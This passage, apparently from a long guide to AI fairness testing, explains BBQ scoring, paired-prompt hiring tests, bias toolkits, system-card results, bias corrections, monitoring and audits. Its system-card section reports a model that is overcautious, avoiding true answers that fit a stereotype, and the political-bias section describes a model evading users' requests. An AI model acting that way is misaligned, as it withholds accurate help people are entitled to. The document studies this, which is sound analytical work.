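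For ambiguous questions, the formula simplifies to the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of opposite answers, divided by the number of questions. In the example this is (15 − 5) / 100. Very different models can therefore get the same score:

| "Unknown" | Follows the stereotype | Contradicts it | Score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80 | 15 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 55 | 45 | 0.10 |
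| 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.00 |

Readers need the accuracy figure to distinguish the model in the third row, which guesses every time, from the one in the second row, which seldom guesses but follows the stereotype whenever it does.

None of the models that Parrish and colleagues tested in 2021 got more than 67.5% of ambiguous questions right, and between 56% and 77% of their errors followed the stereotype. That share was higher for the more capable models. On clear questions, models were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the right answer fitted a stereotype.

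Averages can hide severe bias against one group. In 72 ambiguous questions about two students' rooms, the largest model chose the obese student as the sloppy one 80% of the time and never chose the other student. When asked whose room was neat, it chose the student who was not obese 89% of the time. If the two questions were equally common, the score for this template would be about 0.85. But a category has 25 templates, so if they carried equal weight and the other 24 scored zero, the category's score would be about 0.03.

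BBQ also misses bias that doesn't change the answer. If a model gives "unknown" a probability of 50%, "the girl" 30% and "the boy" 20%, it will normally answer "unknown", which counts as unbiased. UnQover, an earlier benchmark, compares the probabilities and would detect the gap between "the girl" and "the boy". Parrish and colleagues accept that UnQover will catch some biases BBQ misses, but it cannot show that those biases affect anyone. The researchers also warn that a low BBQ score does not prove a model unbiased, especially outside the American culture they wrote the questions for.

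### Different tests with the same name

Researchers still use BBQ widely, but run and score it in different ways. *MASCRDM* (2026) takes the option with the highest length-adjusted probability as the model's answer, instead of having the model write one. This method records one of the three options even for a chatbot that would have refused or asked for more information.

*DeFrame* (2026) uses only the ambiguous questions and counts a refusal as "unknown". Counting refusals this way is reasonable, since refusing to guess is not stereotyping. But a model that refused every question would get a perfect score, and without the clear questions the results would not show that it was useless. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) keeps both kinds of question but replaces accuracy with the F1 score, another measure of correctness.

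*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) uses MBBQ, a multilingual version of BBQ with a different formula for clear questions. The formula compares how many questions the model gets right when the correct answer fits a stereotype and when it doesn't. Suppose there are 50 questions of each kind, and a model gets 45 of the first and 40 of the second right, naming the wrong person in the rest. It has given 55 stereotyped answers (45 right and 10 wrong) and 45 opposite ones. BBQ's original formula gives 2 × 55/100 − 1 = 0.10, while MBBQ's gives (45 − 40) / 100 = 0.05.

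To save time, a tester may run only part of the BBQ benchmark. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4 on the first 100 questions in each of five categories, machine-translated into five languages. Most BBQ templates generate at least 100 questions, so if the file groups questions by template, the first 100 in a category could all be about one stereotype.

Translating a bias test causes a further problem because stereotypes differ between countries. KoBBQ, a Korean version of BBQ, dropped some templates, changed the target group in others, added new ones and checked the targets with a survey. According to *BanglaBBQ* (2026), KoBBQ found that a machine-translated BBQ measured bias differently from the adapted version. A shared language is not enough to make a test suitable for another country either. An Indian benchmark already had questions in Bengali,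 but *BanglaBBQ* wrote and adapted its own for Bangladesh.

### Changing only a name

In a paired-prompt test, the tester gives a model two prompts that are identical except for a name or a protected attribute, then compares the responses. Economists have long tested employers in a similar way by sending out matched CVs. To test a hiring model, an auditor could take 200 CVs and submit each one twice, once with a typically white name and once with a typically Black name. Suppose these are the results:

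| | Invited with the Black name | Rejected with the Black name |
|---|---:|---:|
| Invited with the white name | 60 | 20 |
| Rejected with the white name | 8 | 112 |

The model invites 80 applicants with white names and 68 with Black names, an impact ratio of 0.85, which would pass the four-fifths rule. But the qualifications in each pair are the same, so they cannot explain the gap. The 172 CVs that got the same result under both names say nothing about which name the model favours. The auditor can test the other 28:

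z = (20 − 8) / √(20 + 8) = 2.3

The result is statistically significant. With the same selection rates, the pooled z-test for separate groups of applicants would give only 1.2, so pairing lets an auditor detect smaller gaps. Because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, the auditor should also run each CV several times under each name.

Names are an imperfect signal of race or sex, as Parrish and colleagues stress, and they can also suggest age and social class. On some BBQ questions, two of the models relied on gender stereotypes more when choosing between names such as "Robert" than between labels such as "man". One model also responded differently to "Black" and "African American". Whether a model passes a bias test may therefore depend on the words the test uses.

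A paired test changes only the name on a CV, so it misses bias that works through proxies such as employment gaps. An auditor needs the selection rates of real applicants to find that bias.

A few dozen prompts written by hand may miss subjects on which a model is biased. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes software that searches for them. It generates questions that differ only in an attribute, such as sex, or in a first name. A second model then judges how biased the responses are, not counting refusals, bias the user asked for, or differences that are relevant to the question. The software rewrites the questions that drew the most biased responses and explores new topics. It can find subjects where bias is more likely, such as parental care when the attribute is sex. Because it looks for the worst cases, its results cannot show how often ordinary users encounter bias.

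Short, artificial prompts may also be a poor guide to bias in longer tasks. In 2024, Lum and colleagues compared models' scores on standard short tests for stereotypes about gender and occupation with their bias in bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for English learners. The scores did not correlate significantly, and the model that looked least biased on the short tests was no more likely than chance to be the least biased on the realistic tasks. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and the study covered one kind of stereotype, but it supports Bouchard and colleagues' advice to test a model on the task it will perform.

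### Scoring free text with LangFair

LangFair, which Bouchard and colleagues developed at the US health company CVS Health, takes the user's own prompts instead of a fixed benchmark. It runs each prompt through the model, and can do so many times. An example in the companion paper, *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), generates 25 responses per prompt. If the prompts mention race or sex, the software makes paired versions and generates responses to those as well. It then calculates several kinds of metric:

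- For toxicity, a separate classifier rates each response from 0 to 1.
- For stereotypes, the software counts how often stereotypical words appear alongside words for a particular group, or uses a classifier trained to recognise stereotypes.
- For paired prompts, it compares how positive the two responses sound and how similar they are overall.
- For recommendations, it compares the lists the model suggests to different groups.
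- For yes-or-no decisions, it compares selection and error rates, as general toolkits do.

These scores take little computing power to calculate, even for thousands of responses, but they can miss subtle bias. A job reference that calls a woman "warm and helpful" may sound just as positive as one that calls a man "brilliant", although the second would help more in an application for a research post. Overall similarity is a stricter test, but it can penalise a model for appropriate differences, such as giving men and women different medical advice. LangFair also looks for explicit mentions of a group to decide whether it needs paired prompts. It could miss a CV with a distinctive name and no word for race, unless the user adds such names to the word list.

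The software that scores a model's responses may itself be biased. Parrish and colleagues cite research from 2019 in which hate-speech detectors performed differently on tweets in African American English and in standard American English. Suppose that 2% of a model's responses about each of two groups are actually toxic, and a classifier flags all of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses about group A and 6% of those about group B, the measured toxicity will be about 3% and 8%. The classifier causes the whole gap, so retraining the language model would be the wrong remedy.

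### Why FairLMs checks the data and the scorer

The FairLMs library has 33 bias metrics, 14 components for reducing bias, and 14 diagnostics meant to catch errors by examining the test data and the scorer. Zhang and colleagues added the diagnostics because a bias score depends on the test items and the scorer as well as the model. They found that earlier toolkits could measure a model's bias but lacked such checks.

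The diagnostics cover how well a dataset represents different groups, whether it leaks stereotypes, whether its construction introduced bias, and how the scorer behaves. A tester can use them without running the language model, and so reject a faulty benchmark before spending money on a full test. In the toxicity example, a tester could give the classifier harmless text about each group and compare how often it wrongly labels the text toxic.

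FairLMs also checks that the model can supply what a metric needs, and stops if it can't. WEAT needs embeddings, the original CrowS-Pairs score needs the probabilities of hidden words, and a gap in true positive rates needs predictions, correct answers and each person's group. The library saves the settings, its own version and a digital fingerprint of the data with each result. If the BBQ studies had published such records, readers could see immediately which scores were comparable.

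Users must still decide what proportions would represent groups fairly in a dataset and set the scorer's thresholds. FairLMs is also one of several packages competing to become the common one. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) offered a shared implementation of metrics and remedies a year earlier, also because the existing code was scattered.

### BBQ results in Anthropic's system cards

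Developers often publish a system card with a new model, a document that describes how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives these BBQ results:

| Model | Accuracy, clear questions | Accuracy, ambiguous questions | Bias score, clear | Bias score, ambiguous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 89.9% | 100% | −0.91% | 0.03% |
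| Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 100% | −2.00% | 0.02% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84.1% | 99.9% | −1.84% | 0.10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.4% | 98.6% | 1.77% | 0.55% |

The ambiguous questions are now so easy that they don't distinguish the best models from each other. Sonnet 5 makes far fewer errors than the models of 2021, but if Anthropic uses the original formula, about 70% of its errors follow the stereotype, which is close to the proportion for those earlier models.

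The clear questions are now the harder ones, the reverse of 2021. Crowd workers got 95.7% right on a sample of both kinds of question, so Mythos 5.1's 89.9% is surprisingly low for a model that can do advanced mathematics. Anthropic's explanation of the negative score suggests that the model is too cautious. It is slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the right answer would confirm a stereotype. If all its errors were "cannot be determined" answers, its correct answers to 1,000 clear questions would include about eight fewer that fit a stereotype than that contradict one. The effect is small, but a model that avoids true statements because they sound prejudiced could mislead someone who asks it to summarise a witness statement.

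Even the rows of this table are not fully comparable. Anthropic switched off "thinking", the reasoning a model writes before its answer, for models that can work without it. Elsewhere the card indicates that this includes the Opus and Sonnet models but not the Mythos models, so some of Mythos 5.1's lead over Opus 5 may come from the extra reasoning. Anthropic also updated its BBQ software before this release, which slightly changed the scores of older models, so readers should not combine figures from different cards to track progress.

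### Political bias

Anthropic also tests for political bias with 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing positions on 150 topics. A Claude model judges whether the two responses in each pair are comparable in depth and quality. It separately records refusals and whether the responses acknowledge other views. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of the prompts, down from 5.1%. Most of the improvement was on requests for persuasive arguments and humorous stories with a political message. These results are for the model without the standing instructions Anthropic gives it on its own website, which tell it to be even-handed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

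Anthropic trains Claude to meet the same standard of even-handedness that its political bias test measures (*Measuring political bias in Claude*, 2025). A high score is good evidence that the training worked, but people who define neutrality differently may not accept it as proof that Claude is neutral. Some might prefer a model that declines to write political persuasion at all.

The choice of judge also affects the results. In 2025, Anthropic ran the test on six models from five companies. eWeek's *Anthropic* reports scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic then had GPT-5 judge a sample of 250 prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 and the original judge differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when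 one response was neutral and polite but did not do what the user asked. Llama 4's low score depends partly on whether evasion counts as bias, and the top four models are so close that another judge might well rank them differently.

OpenAI defined political bias differently when it tested GPT-5. It used about 500 prompts, covering about 100 topics from five political perspectives each. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests* lists the five faults an automated judge checked for: dismissing the user's view, escalating the user's language, expressing its own political opinions, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than two earlier OpenAI models. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports that OpenAI considers political bias an open research problem, with no industry-wide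 definition.

Nobody can convert a 30% fall on OpenAI's scale into a score on Anthropic's. A model that stated a political opinion in both responses to a pair of prompts might pass Anthropic's test if the responses were equally thorough, but it would lose marks on OpenAI's. A fair comparison would require running both companies' models on the same prompts with the same judges. Anthropic has published its test as open-source software, so outsiders could do this without waiting for the companies to agree on a definition of bias.

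## Correcting bias and monitoring for it

A developer who finds bias can change the data, the training process or the finished model's outputs, or choose a different model. All of these can shrink a measured gap, but they often make things worse for people the chosen metric leaves out.

### What testers can find at each stage

Suppose the employer in the earlier example is still planning its hiring model. It can ask what the model should predict, who wrote the job ratings that will be used as labels, and how many people from each group are in the records. It can also compare base rates. If the records describe 60% of group A and 30% of group B as qualified, the employer should find out why before training a model on them. If prejudiced ratings are the cause, it can choose another target without wasting any work. If it discovers the problem after release, it will need new labels, a new model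 and new tests, and it will already have turned people away.

However, checking the data cannot show which patterns a model will learn. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated two groups with different base rates. A decision tree model missed true cases at almost the same rate in both groups, with a gap of 0.3 percentage points. Applying a common correction to the data before training widened the gap to 4.3 points.

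Testers can run a trained model on records that were not used to build it. This is the last chance to fix a fault before it affects anyone, but the records describe past applicants. Testers can find out who applies next year and whether recruiters follow the model's recommendations only once the model is used in real decisions.

### Before training: reweighing

Reweighing leaves the training records unchanged but makes some count for more than others. Each record gets this weight:

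weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this group and outcome if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. Suppose the 200 applicants in the example are the training data and "qualified" is the outcome. Half are in group A and 45% are qualified, so 22.5% would be qualified members of group A if group and outcome were unrelated. The actual share is 30%, so their weight is 0.225 / 0.30 = 0.75.

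| | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qualified, group A | 60 | 0.75 | 45 |
| Unqualified, group A | 40 | 1.375 | 55 |
| Qualified, group B | 30 | 1.5 | 45 |
| Unqualified, group B | 70 | 0.786 | 55 |

After weighting, 45% of each group counts as qualified, so the algorithm gains nothing by learning that group B has a lower base rate.

Ionescu and colleagues also worked out what this does to people's scores. In logistic regression, a simple type of model, reweighing moves everyone in a group by the same amount if the model knows each person's group:

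shift = log-odds of the overall base rate − log-odds of the group's base rate

The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p / (1 − p)]. In the example, if the ordinary model gives an applicant a 50% chance of being qualified, the shift would lower that estimate to 35% for someone from group A and raise it to 66% for someone from group B. When groups differ in size, the overall base rate is closer to that of the larger group, so the smaller group gets the bigger shift.

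That can hurt a small group with a high base rate. Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people each. In one scenario, a condition affected 13.5% of a minority and 10% of the majority. Reweighing roughly halved the difference in how often the model flagged the two groups and changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The gap in missed cases also shrank, from 10.3 points to 2.1, but about three-quarters of that reduction came from missing more cases in the minority. The model missed 36.8% of the minority's cases, up from 30.7%, or 82 more per 10,000 minority members. A developer who looked only at the gaps and the accuracy would not notice this harm.

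The simulations assumed accurate records. If doctors screen minority mothers less often for postpartum depression, the records will understate how many have it, and reweighing may partly correct for this by raising their scores. Reweighing can therefore help or harm a group depending on whether its recorded base rate is accurate, which can't be determined from the weights.

### During training: reductions

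Fairlearn's reductions method retrains a model repeatedly while changing the cost of its decisions. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, designed it to work with almost any learning algorithm. The developer chooses a metric and the largest acceptable gap. For selection rates, the software then takes these steps:

1. It trains an ordinary model and measures the gap.
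2. If the gap is too large, it adds a charge for selecting people from the favoured group and a discount for selecting people from the other.
3. It turns these costs into new weights for the training records and trains another model.
4. It keeps adjusting the charges and retraining until further changes would make little difference.

Suppose a wrong decision carries a penalty of 1, and selecting anyone from group B reduces the penalty by 0.3. For a qualified applicant from group B, the penalty is 1 for rejection and −0.3 for selection, so the record gets a weight of 1.3, the difference between the two. For an unqualified applicant from group B, the penalty is 0.7 for selection and 0 for rejection, so the weight is 0.7. If the reduction were greater than 1, selecting even an unqualified applicant from group B would carry a lower penalty than rejecting them, and the software would relabel the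 record as one to select.

The final product is a mixture of the trained models, from which the software picks one at random for each decision. Agarwal and colleagues proved that this mixture comes close to the lowest training error possible within the chosen limit. But two applicants with identical records could get different answers, which an employer would struggle to explain to the one it rejected.

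The limit is also easy to misread because, according to Fairlearn's *Reductions*, it applies to the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate. Two groups can therefore differ by up to twice the limit. With the example's overall selection rate of 41.5%, a five-point limit would allow group rates of 46.5% and 36.5%. The impact ratio would be 0.78, which still fails the four-fifths rule.

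### After training: separate thresholds

The simplest correction changes the score people need to be selected, without changing the model. As Fairlearn's *Mitigation* describes, its ThresholdOptimizer takes a finished model and each person's group, then adjusts the predictions to satisfy a chosen metric. In the example, a lower threshold for group B could raise its selections from 31 to the 42 needed for an impact ratio of 0.8. This is quick and needs no retraining, so it suits a model bought from a vendor. But the employer must know every applicant's group when it makes the decision.

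The US ban on separate cut-off scores rules this out in hiring. The ban, set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 42* (2011), also covers adjusting employment test scores, and it applies to colour, religion and national origin as well as race and sex. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) concludes that the ban makes corrections after training hard to justify in US employment. It finds that EU law, too, more readily accommodates corrections made before or during training.

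This distinction does not hold mathematically. In the reweighing example, shifting everyone's scores has the same effect as keeping the original scores and replacing the 50% threshold with 65% for group A and 34% for group B. An employer that reweighed its data and gave the model each applicant's group might therefore have to explain to a court how this differs from using separate cut-offs.

Leaving group membership out of a model's inputs weakens the objection that the model commits disparate treatment, but may not defeat it. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) argues that a model trained under a fairness constraint can infer people's groups from other features and systematically treat those groups differently, which could itself be disparate treatment.

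### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A developer can also train many models and choose among them. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that equally accurate models often select different people, so some will have smaller gaps. Lawyers call an equally effective option with less disparate impact a less discriminatory alternative, and an employer can lose a US disparate-impact case because one was available.

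Here is a possible alternative to the example model:

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right decisions in group A | 84 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| Right decisions in group B | 87 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| Selection rates, A and B | 52% and 31% | 46% and 39% |
| Impact ratio | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Qualified applicants selected, A and B | 80% and 80% | 75% and 93% |

The alternative is just as accurate for each group and passes the four-fifths rule. But it rejects a quarter of the qualified applicants in group A and only 7% of those in group B, so it is the more discriminatory of the two by the equal opportunity criterion.

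Researchers also differ on how accurate an alternative model must be. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) requires equal performance overall, so the alternative could do worse for one group if it did better for the other. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires it to be at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and better on at least one of these measures.

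Nobody can train every possible model, so sceptics worry that a duty to search would never end. *Statistical Guarantees* describes a procedure for estimating the value of further searching, which a firm can use to show it has done enough. Searching is harder for outsiders because the straightforward methods require the trained model or much of its training data, according to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), and plaintiffs seldom start with either.

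US lenders now have a weaker legal reason to search for less discriminatory alternatives. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, published a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. Under the old rule, a lender could keep a harmful practice only if no less discriminatory alternative could reasonably meet its business need, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The change took effect on 21 July, although Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts might not accept the bureau's reading. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some state laws cover other loans too, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair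 Lending Enforcement* (2026).

### How much the corrections help

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight corrections on six tasks, using public data on income, reoffending and credit. On average, the corrections cut the gap in selection rates by 34% to 60%, depending on the task. The table shows some results for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, with gaps between men and women in percentage points.

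| Correction | Stage | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 84.9% | 18.1 | 9.6 |
| Correlation tuning | Before training | 84.5% | 13.3 | 2.8 |
| Adversarial debiasing | During training | 84.1% | 4.8 | 21.8 |
| Equalized odds processing | After training | 82.6% | 10.5 | 3.7 |
| Changing borderline decisions | After training | 77.6% | 3.6 | 15.7 |
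| Average of all eight | – | 83.4% | 10.8 | 9.3 |

Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict people's sex from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when those predictions are accurate. It removed most of the gap in selection rates and lowered accuracy by less than a point, but more than doubled the gap in true positive rates. This conflict between metrics arises when base rates differ. Correlation tuning narrowed both gaps, which shows that several metrics can improve at once despite the conflict, but it left a 13-point gap in selection rates.

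A method that works for one attribute can fail for another. On the reoffending data, adversarial debiasing cut the racial gap in selection rates from 28.7 points to 13.7. When Li and colleagues used it to correct for sex on the same data, the gap between men and women widened from 28.4 points to 34.8.

The averages do not show which group gains and which loses. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, applied eight corrections to 32 combinations of model, dataset and single attribute. The favoured group's selection rate fell significantly in 52% of the results, and the disadvantaged group's rose in 64%. Reweighing, for example, lowered the favoured group's average rate from 48.9% to 44.6% and raised the disadvantaged group's from 34.8% to 38.5%. Earlier studies of image and text models had found corrections that closed gaps by lowering performance for everyone.

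Losses for the favoured group are not necessarily unjust, since some of its members may have been selected because of biased labels, but Chen and colleagues worry that people who see fairness as a zero-sum contest will resist it. They applied a correction only to the disadvantaged group, which kept that group's gains without reducing the other group's selection rate. Overall accuracy was similar to when they applied the correction to everyone, and the total selection rate was only about one point higher. But the approach would not help an employer with a fixed number of jobs, and treating applicants differently by race or sex would face the same legal obstacle as using separate thresholds.

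### Whether the gains survive new data

A correction that works on one set of test data may fail on another. In *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026) predicted crime rates in the electoral wards of Bristol, England. Their models' errors differed between wards with high and low shares of particular ethnic or religious groups. The researchers tried four corrections on four types of model for four such groups, and counted a correction as effective if it narrowed the gap in errors by more than 25%. When they trained on data from 2016 to 2021 and tested on 2022, 3 of the 64 attempts were effective. When they mixed the years and tested on a random fifth of the data, 6 of the 64 were.

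Bo and colleagues blame changes in the data, such as wider eligibility for free school meals from 2018 and the drop in crime during COVID-19 lockdowns. Information on race and religion was also out of date, because it came from a census held every ten years. These changes may explain why fewer corrections worked on the later year, but they cannot be the main problem, since 58 of 64 attempts failed even when the years were mixed. The study covers one city, and its corrections mostly add or reweight records, which does not necessarily reduce a gap in errors.

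Test data can also make a correction look better than it is. Some researchers have tried to reduce bias by having a language model make predictions from a few carefully chosen examples. Li and colleagues found that earlier studies had tested this approach on data with equal numbers from each group and outcome. On data with the natural mix, the average gap in selection rates between groups was more than twice as large. Conventional corrections did better than this approach with all five language models the team tested, including GPT-5, though developers have since released stronger ones.

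A developer should test a correction on the newest data available and with metrics it was not designed to improve. The questions that Das and colleagues found from users of fairness libraries suggest that many developers do not know how to do this.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring means repeating bias tests on a model's real decisions. For the hiring model, an employer might track:

- how many people from each group apply, and how many do not state their group;
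- selection rates and impact ratios for each job;
- how often recruiters overrule the model for members of each group;
- error rates and predictive values, once the employer has job ratings for the people it hired.

These figures can change even when the model has not. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) examines cases where a group's base rate changes but its qualified and unqualified members otherwise look the same to the model as before. Some metrics then stay fixed while others drift. The example model would still select 80% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants, so it would keep passing equal opportunity and equalized odds. But if better schooling raised group B's base rate from 30% to 50%, its selection rate would rise from 31% to 45% and the impact ratio from 0.60 to 0.87, so the employer would pass the four-fifths rule with the same model. If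 the base rate fell to 20%, the ratio would drop to 0.46.

How often to check depends on how fast data accumulate. With selection rates around 40%, a five-point gap becomes statistically significant at about 740 applicants per group, which would take 15 months for an employer that gets 50 a month from each group. Testing each month separately would miss most gaps of this size and raise false alarms. Even if the model treated everyone alike, twelve monthly tests at the 5% level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. A sensible compromise is to test the accumulated data every few months, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for the repeated tests. The employer should also run an extra check whenever it changes the model or the job requirements.

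Error rates take longer to measure because the outcomes aren't known right away. A test like ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS needs two years of follow-up to learn who reoffended, and a developer may have replaced the model by then.

Some outcomes are never observed, such as how the people an employer rejected would have performed. If the employer in the example hired everyone the model selected, it would eventually learn which of them were qualified and could calculate the predictive values. But it would not know how many of the 69 people it rejected from group B were qualified, so that group's true positive rate could be anywhere from 26% to 100%. The employer could confirm that its model fails demographic parity and predictive parity, but not that it passes equal opportunity and equalized odds.

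Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Identification and Inference* develops a statistical test for less discriminatory alternatives that accounts for the problem, but better data would help more. To collect it, the employer could interview a random sample of the applicants its model rejects. A lender could approve a random sample of the loans its model would refuse, though it would bear the extra defaults.

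## How a bias audit is carried out and who may carry it out

An employer that tests, corrects and monitors its own model still has to convince applicants and regulators that it did so properly. A bias audit can help, but people use "audit" for very different kinds of work. In *Opening AI's black box* (Scheffler, 2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa defines an AI audit as a way to understand a system "without direct access to the internals". A California law signed in September 2026 covers only audits of a company's internal controls, processes and systems, which require that access.

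### Outcome audits and process audits

An outcome audit measures a system's effects on people, for example by calculating each group's selection rate. A process audit examines how an organisation designs, tests and supervises the system. Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar* (2023) cites New York City's audit law as an example of outcome auditing and the EU AI Act as an example of process auditing.

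An organisation can pass a process audit and fail an outcome audit, or the reverse. If the employer with 200 applicants documents every test, reviews its model each year and has a manager approve each release, it could pass a process audit with an impact ratio of 0.60, provided its own rules set no minimum. A rival that never tests anything might have a ratio of 0.95 by luck and pass an outcome audit, but nothing would stop its next model from doing much worse. Outcome audits give better evidence of whether a system has harmed anyone, while process audits are more informative about future versions and may be the only option when a company has too few applicants for a statistical test.

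### The steps of an audit

In 2023 Mona Sloane, a researcher at New York University, told Bloomberg Government that AI audits had no standard and that firms were racing to set one through their own practice. An audit of the hiring model would involve roughly these steps:

| Step | What the auditor does | Where two competent auditors could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Names the system, version and period | The model alone, or recruiters' decisions too |
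| Objective | Finds out what the model predicts and why | Accept job ratings as a measure of ability, or question them |
| Access | Agrees what the client will provide | Rely on the client's summary, or insist on raw records |
| Data | Chooses records and deals with gaps | Leave out people of unknown race, or estimate it |
| Groups and metrics | Decides whom and what to compare | Selection rates for men and women, or error rates for women over 50 |
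| Tests | Calculates gaps and checks for chance | Pool all jobs, or test each one |
| Findings | Judges whether a gap matters | Call a ratio of 0.79 a failure, or a borderline result |
| Publication | Settles who sees the report | The client, a regulator or everyone |
| Follow-up | Checks whether the client fixed the faults | Retest after every update, or once a year |

Even if each step had only two defensible options, there would be 512 ways to audit one model. Many would lead to the same verdict, but a single choice can reverse it, such as whether to audit the model alone or the whole hiring process. Suppose recruiters read the CVs of everyone the model selects, then interview 26 of the 52 people from group A and 22 of the 31 from group B. They have then interviewed 26% of all group A applicants and 22% of all group B applicants, a ratio of 0.85. The whole process would pass the four-fifths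 rule, even though the model alone would fail it with a ratio of 0.60.

Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, told Bloomberg Government that disparate impact arises when a manager makes the decision, but that auditors should also worry about how the tool influences that decision. Another reason to test the model separately is *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), in which the US Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not by itself excuse a test that screens out a disproportionate number of Black candidates.

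Clients may prefer a narrow audit. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told the EEOC that in his experience vendors read the agency's guidelines and "test only those things". A vendor that followed the 1978 hiring guidelines would have tested for bias by race and sex but not by age or disability.

Auditors can also describe the same numbers differently. If the impact ratio is below 0.8 but the gap is not statistically significant, one auditor might report no significant evidence of adverse impact, while another might report that the sample was too small to draw a conclusion. Both would be right, but the client would much rather publish the first statement.

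### The health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

The objective needs the closest attention because a mistake in it can go undetected in every later test. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as additional appointments and help from dedicated nurses. The extra care was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted patients' medical costs.

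The researchers obtained scores, insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses, compared with 1.2 for white patients. They also had almost twice as many emergency visits but fewer outpatient visits, and their care cost only 12% more. Because of unequal access to care, the health system spent less on a Black patient than on an equally sick white patient. A model that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how much care Black patients needed.

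The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile. An auditor could have tested the algorithm in at least three ways:

| Test | Result | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | Black patients were 12% of the records and about 18% of automatic selections | Favours Black patients |
| Accuracy of predicted costs | About equal for both groups | Fair |
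| Illness at the automatic cut-off | 4.8 chronic conditions for Black patients, 3.8 for white patients | Disadvantages Black patients |

White patients would have had an impact ratio of about 0.6 on the selection-rate test, so an auditor applying the four-fifths rule might have concluded that they were disadvantaged. The cost test would have shown no problem, since the models predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes. Obermeyer and colleagues knew that no model can satisfy every metric, so they chose the comparison closest to the programme's purpose, which was how sick Black and white patients with the same score were. At the cut-off, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

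Removing this disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. A new target would achieve this full increase only if it measured need without bias. A count of diagnosed illnesses, for instance, would miss some illness in people who seldom see a doctor.

Later researchers have turned this lesson into practical checks. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the question of whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method for comparing possible targets. Its developers tested it on total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, and report that it could identify the least biased target using a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

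The target also affects which inputs a model should use. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this question with the same health example. Suppose people who live near a hospital use more care without being any sicker. Adding distance to the hospital as an input would improve the model's predictions of cost but could worsen its ranking of patients by need. An auditor who checks only how well the model predicts its target would count the extra input as an improvement.

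In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue that every important audit should establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. They warn that an audit that skips these questions can lend technical authority to a political choice that nobody examined, which they call "bias laundering". Their proposal would probably have exposed the cost target, because the developer would have had to explain why it used cost to measure need. However, auditors are more likely to disagree about whether a target is legitimate than about a selection rate, and a hired auditor cannot force a client to change its goals.

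### Working out who belongs to which group

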